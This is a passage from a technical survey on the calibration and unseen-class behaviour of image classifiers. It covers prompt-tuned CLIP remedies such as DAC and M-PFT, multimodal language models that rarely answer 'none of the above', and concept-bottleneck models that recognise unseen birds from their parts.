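Users often adapt CLIP to their own pictures. Prompt tuning does this with little compute. It leaves both networks unchanged and replaces words such as "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors. The class name still follows these vectors, so the tuned model can also score classes that had no pictures in the tuning data. Papers on this method call them new or novel classes. They are absent classes in the sense used earlier, provided that CLIP's pre-training data included them.

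Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tuned CLIP on some of the classes in each of 11 image datasets, using 16 images per class. They then measured calibration on the remaining classes, with the correct names included among the candidate labels. With CoOp, an early prompt-tuning method, the calibration error was 3.0% on the classes used for tuning and 13.8% on the others. Tuned models tended to be underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second.

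A single temperature can't correct the calibration error on both the tuned classes and the absent ones. Fitting it on pictures of the absent classes, which a user would not normally have, lowered their error to 7.6% but raised the error on the tuned classes to 13.1%. Fitting it on the tuned classes left the error on the absent classes at 13.0%. With another tuning method on ImageNet, fitting on the tuned classes raised the error on the absent classes from 1.6% to 3.9%.

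Wang and colleagues found that confidence was highest for class names whose text vectors lay far from those of the tuned classes. Their remedy, distance-aware calibration (DAC), measures how much tuning has moved a name away from them. Let d be the average distance from the name's vector to its five nearest tuned classes before tuning, and d′ the same distance afterwards. If the model predicts an absent class, DAC multiplies all its logits by

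γ = e^(−d′) / e^(−d) = e^(d − d′).

If tuning has increased the distance from 0.5 to 0.8, γ is 0.74. A gap of 3 between the two highest logits then shrinks to 2.2. With two classes, this lowers the confidence from 95% to 90%. The predicted class stays the same. DAC needs only the class names, and it cut CoOp's average error on absent classes from 13.8% to 7.0%.

Other researchers have changed the tuning itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds a penalty based on nouns related to the tuned classes but not among them, such as "military plane" for a list of aircraft models. This resembles training on stand-ins for unseen classes, but uses words instead of pictures. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) bases its method on how far fine-tuning has shifted the logits, which it found to be associated with calibration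 error.

In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the gap between the two highest logits. Prompt tuning tends to narrow this gap on the classes used in tuning and widen it on absent ones. Rewarding wide gaps during tuning improves calibration on the tuned classes but can worsen it on the absent ones, because the gap also widens when the top answer is wrong. They therefore add a penalty that keeps the average and spread of the text vectors close to their original values.

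*M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) instead holds each class's vector near its own starting point. If tuning turns a text vector of length 1 through an angle θ, the vector moves by 2 sin(θ/2), so with CLIP's factor of 100 the logit can change by at most 200 sin(θ/2). At 5° this limit is 8.7, more than enough to change an even choice into near certainty. M-PFT penalises θ² and also pushes the most similar classes apart. With the tuning method MaPLe, the penalty on θ alone lowered the error on absent classes from 6.2% to 4.3%. Pushing classes apart raised it to 6.8% on its own, but combining the two lowered it to 4.1%.

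The comparison of remedies covered nine tuning methods and ten image collections. The table gives the calibration error on classes absent from the tuning data for five of the methods, along with the average for all nine. CLIP's error was about 4.5% before any tuning.

| Tuning method | No correction | DAC | M-PFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 12.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| ProDA | 9.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| MaPLe | 6.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
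| KgCoOp | 3.9% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| MMRL | 3.7% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Average of nine | 6.0% | 4.7% | 3.9% |

Severe overconfidence on absent classes therefore comes from particular tuning methods. KgCoOp and MMRL had lower errors than untuned CLIP even without a correction, and applying the DAC correction increased the errors of both. The details of training also matter, since Wang and colleagues had measured an error of only 4.3% for ProDA, on a slightly different set of collections.

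The standard test scores classes absent from fine-tuning only against each other, so good calibration on it does not mean that the choice of class is unbiased. Mai and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP favoured the classes it was tuned on when it had to choose among all classes. *Representation Calibration and Uncertainty Guidance for Class-Incremental Learning* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that adapting CLIP separately to each task has a related weakness, because an encoder adapted to one task may closely match pictures from another task to its own task's class names.

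None of these calibration results concerns pictures whose class is unlisted.

### A strong classifier's confidence on known classes

Pre-training can also make a classifier more confident on the classes it knows. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from copying, reports a median confidence of 99.96% for a 50-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. A 110-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, which has half as many classes, had a median of 99.4%.

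Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that a classifier's strength affects its confidence more than the number of classes does. Their comparison of two networks can't establish this, because the networks also differed in design and data. Tiny-ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, so the pre-trained network had already learned these classes and may have been trained on some of the same pictures.

These figures cover known classes only. A median confidence of 99.96% does not prove overconfidence even on those classes, since most of the answers may be right. But it does mean that a 99% threshold would reject fewer than half of the known-class pictures, so a user can't assume that an answer above it is exceptionally safe. The study did not test how many pictures of unseen classes would also pass.

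### Multimodal language models as classifiers

Multimodal language models accept images and answer in text, so they can in principle name anything. Kisel and colleagues compared two ways of using them as ImageNet classifiers. In one, the model received all 1,000 class names and had to choose one. In the other, it named the object freely, and a text encoder matched its answer to the nearest ImageNet class. Measured against the original ImageNet labels, free naming raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision from 43% to 62% and that of Qwen3-VL from 64% to 69%. For GPT-4o and InternVL3.5, choosing from the list was more accurate by four or five percentage points.

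The relabelled collection also contained 1,345 pictures that fitted none of the 1,000 classes. The models were given the list of classes and told to choose from it, but they sometimes gave a name that wasn't on it. The table shows how often this happened.

| Model | Pictures whose one original label was right | Pictures that fitted no class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 16.4% |
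| Qwen3-VL | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 23.6% | 42.5% |

All four models answered outside the list more often when no listed name fitted the picture, so their answers contained some evidence of a missing class. But they still chose a listed name for 57% to 97% of those pictures. These rates partly reflect how closely the models followed instructions, since the instructions offered no "none of these" option. The study did not report the models' confidence.

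Researchers usually score such models by matching each free-form answer to the nearest listed class name. This raises accuracy but hides the difference between answers on the list and answers outside it. For example, "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class, may be counted as "albatross". Kisel and colleagues also counted any answer as correct when a picture fitted no class.

Letting a model reject every option does not always prevent a wrong answer. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave multimodal models pictures of birds and dogs with several written descriptions to choose from. When they removed the right description and offered "None of the above", the models chose it in only 3% to 33.5% of cases. The lowest rate is far below chance. When the right description was available, and all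 the descriptions were long and left out the class names, three commercial models picked it 65% to 86% of the time.

Part of this failure may come from the length of the answer options. The same study found that the models tend to choose longer options. GPT-4o's accuracy on birds fell from 71% to 45% when the right description was shorter than the wrong ones. "None of the above" is very short, so models may choose it less often partly because of its length and partly because they fail to detect that no other option fits.

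Other tests gave similar results. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) found that models asked to pick every fitting label from a short list often failed to answer "None" when none fitted. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested multiple-choice questions about videos, rather than classification, and found that models' confidence stayed almost the same after the right option was removed. Many of the models in these studies are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

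### Recognising unseen classes from their attributes

A classifier can use a description of a class in place of both its name and its pictures. A system that recognises beaks, wings and tails should be able to identify a bird it has never seen by using a table that lists the parts of each species. These classes are unseen in the strict sense, because the classifier trains on no pictures of them, but their descriptions are in the table.

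Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn birds in *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026). Each of the 50 classes is a unique combination of five parts. The networks trained on 40 classes, and the other ten combined familiar parts in new ways. The system certifies a class if the parts it predicts fit exactly one row in a table of each class's parts, and otherwise abstains.

The usual design, a joint concept bottleneck model, uses one network to read all the parts from the whole picture. On the unseen classes, 93% of its certified answers were wrong. In a retrained version, 99.8% of the wrong answers were training classes. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other 49 classes, 82% would have been training classes.

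The network had learned to guess parts from each other. In one example, an unseen bird differed from a familiar one only in its wing. The network reported the wing that had accompanied that beak in training, so the parts matched the familiar bird perfectly and the mistake could not be detected from the table. The network identified tails correctly for only 26% of birds from unseen classes, compared with at least 94% for every part on birds from training classes.

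The joint model loses much of its accuracy because the training classes compete with the unseen ones. When it could not abstain, it chose correctly 68% of the time among the ten unseen classes, but only 9% of the time among all 50. Mai and colleagues found the same pattern after fine-tuning. Here, though, the part readings were often wrong too, and the certificates remained unreliable even with the training classes removed. The system then certified fewer than 5% of the pictures and was wrong on 26% of those.

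Ngo and colleagues obtained much better results by cropping each part of the bird from the picture and processing it separately. This system certified 52% of the unseen-class pictures and was wrong on 0.4% of them. Separate networks that still saw the whole bird were wrong on 33%, which fell to 5.6% when they were trained only on the parts visible in each picture. The system using cropped parts was less accurate on the training classes, at 60% compared with 70% for the joint model.

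These were small networks, though the designs ranked the same with larger ones. Reading the parts separately worked less well on real photographs of traffic signs, where it reduced the share of wrong certificates from 99.8% to 67%. Most of the remaining errors came from misread pictograms.

Handwriting recognition shows a milder bias. Chew, Chanda and colleagues (2026), in *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning*, started from a system that describes words by the shapes and positions of their letters. It recognised about 93% of words it had trained on and 77% of new ones. They added many small classifiers that vote on whether a word was in the training data, and the system treats it as a training word only if well over half vote yes. It then searches only the matching part of the vocabulary. This improved accuracy on unseen words by more than 20% in relative terms over established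 methods. Like calibrated stacking, the method corrects a known bias towards the training classes, but it can only recognise words in a fixed vocabulary.
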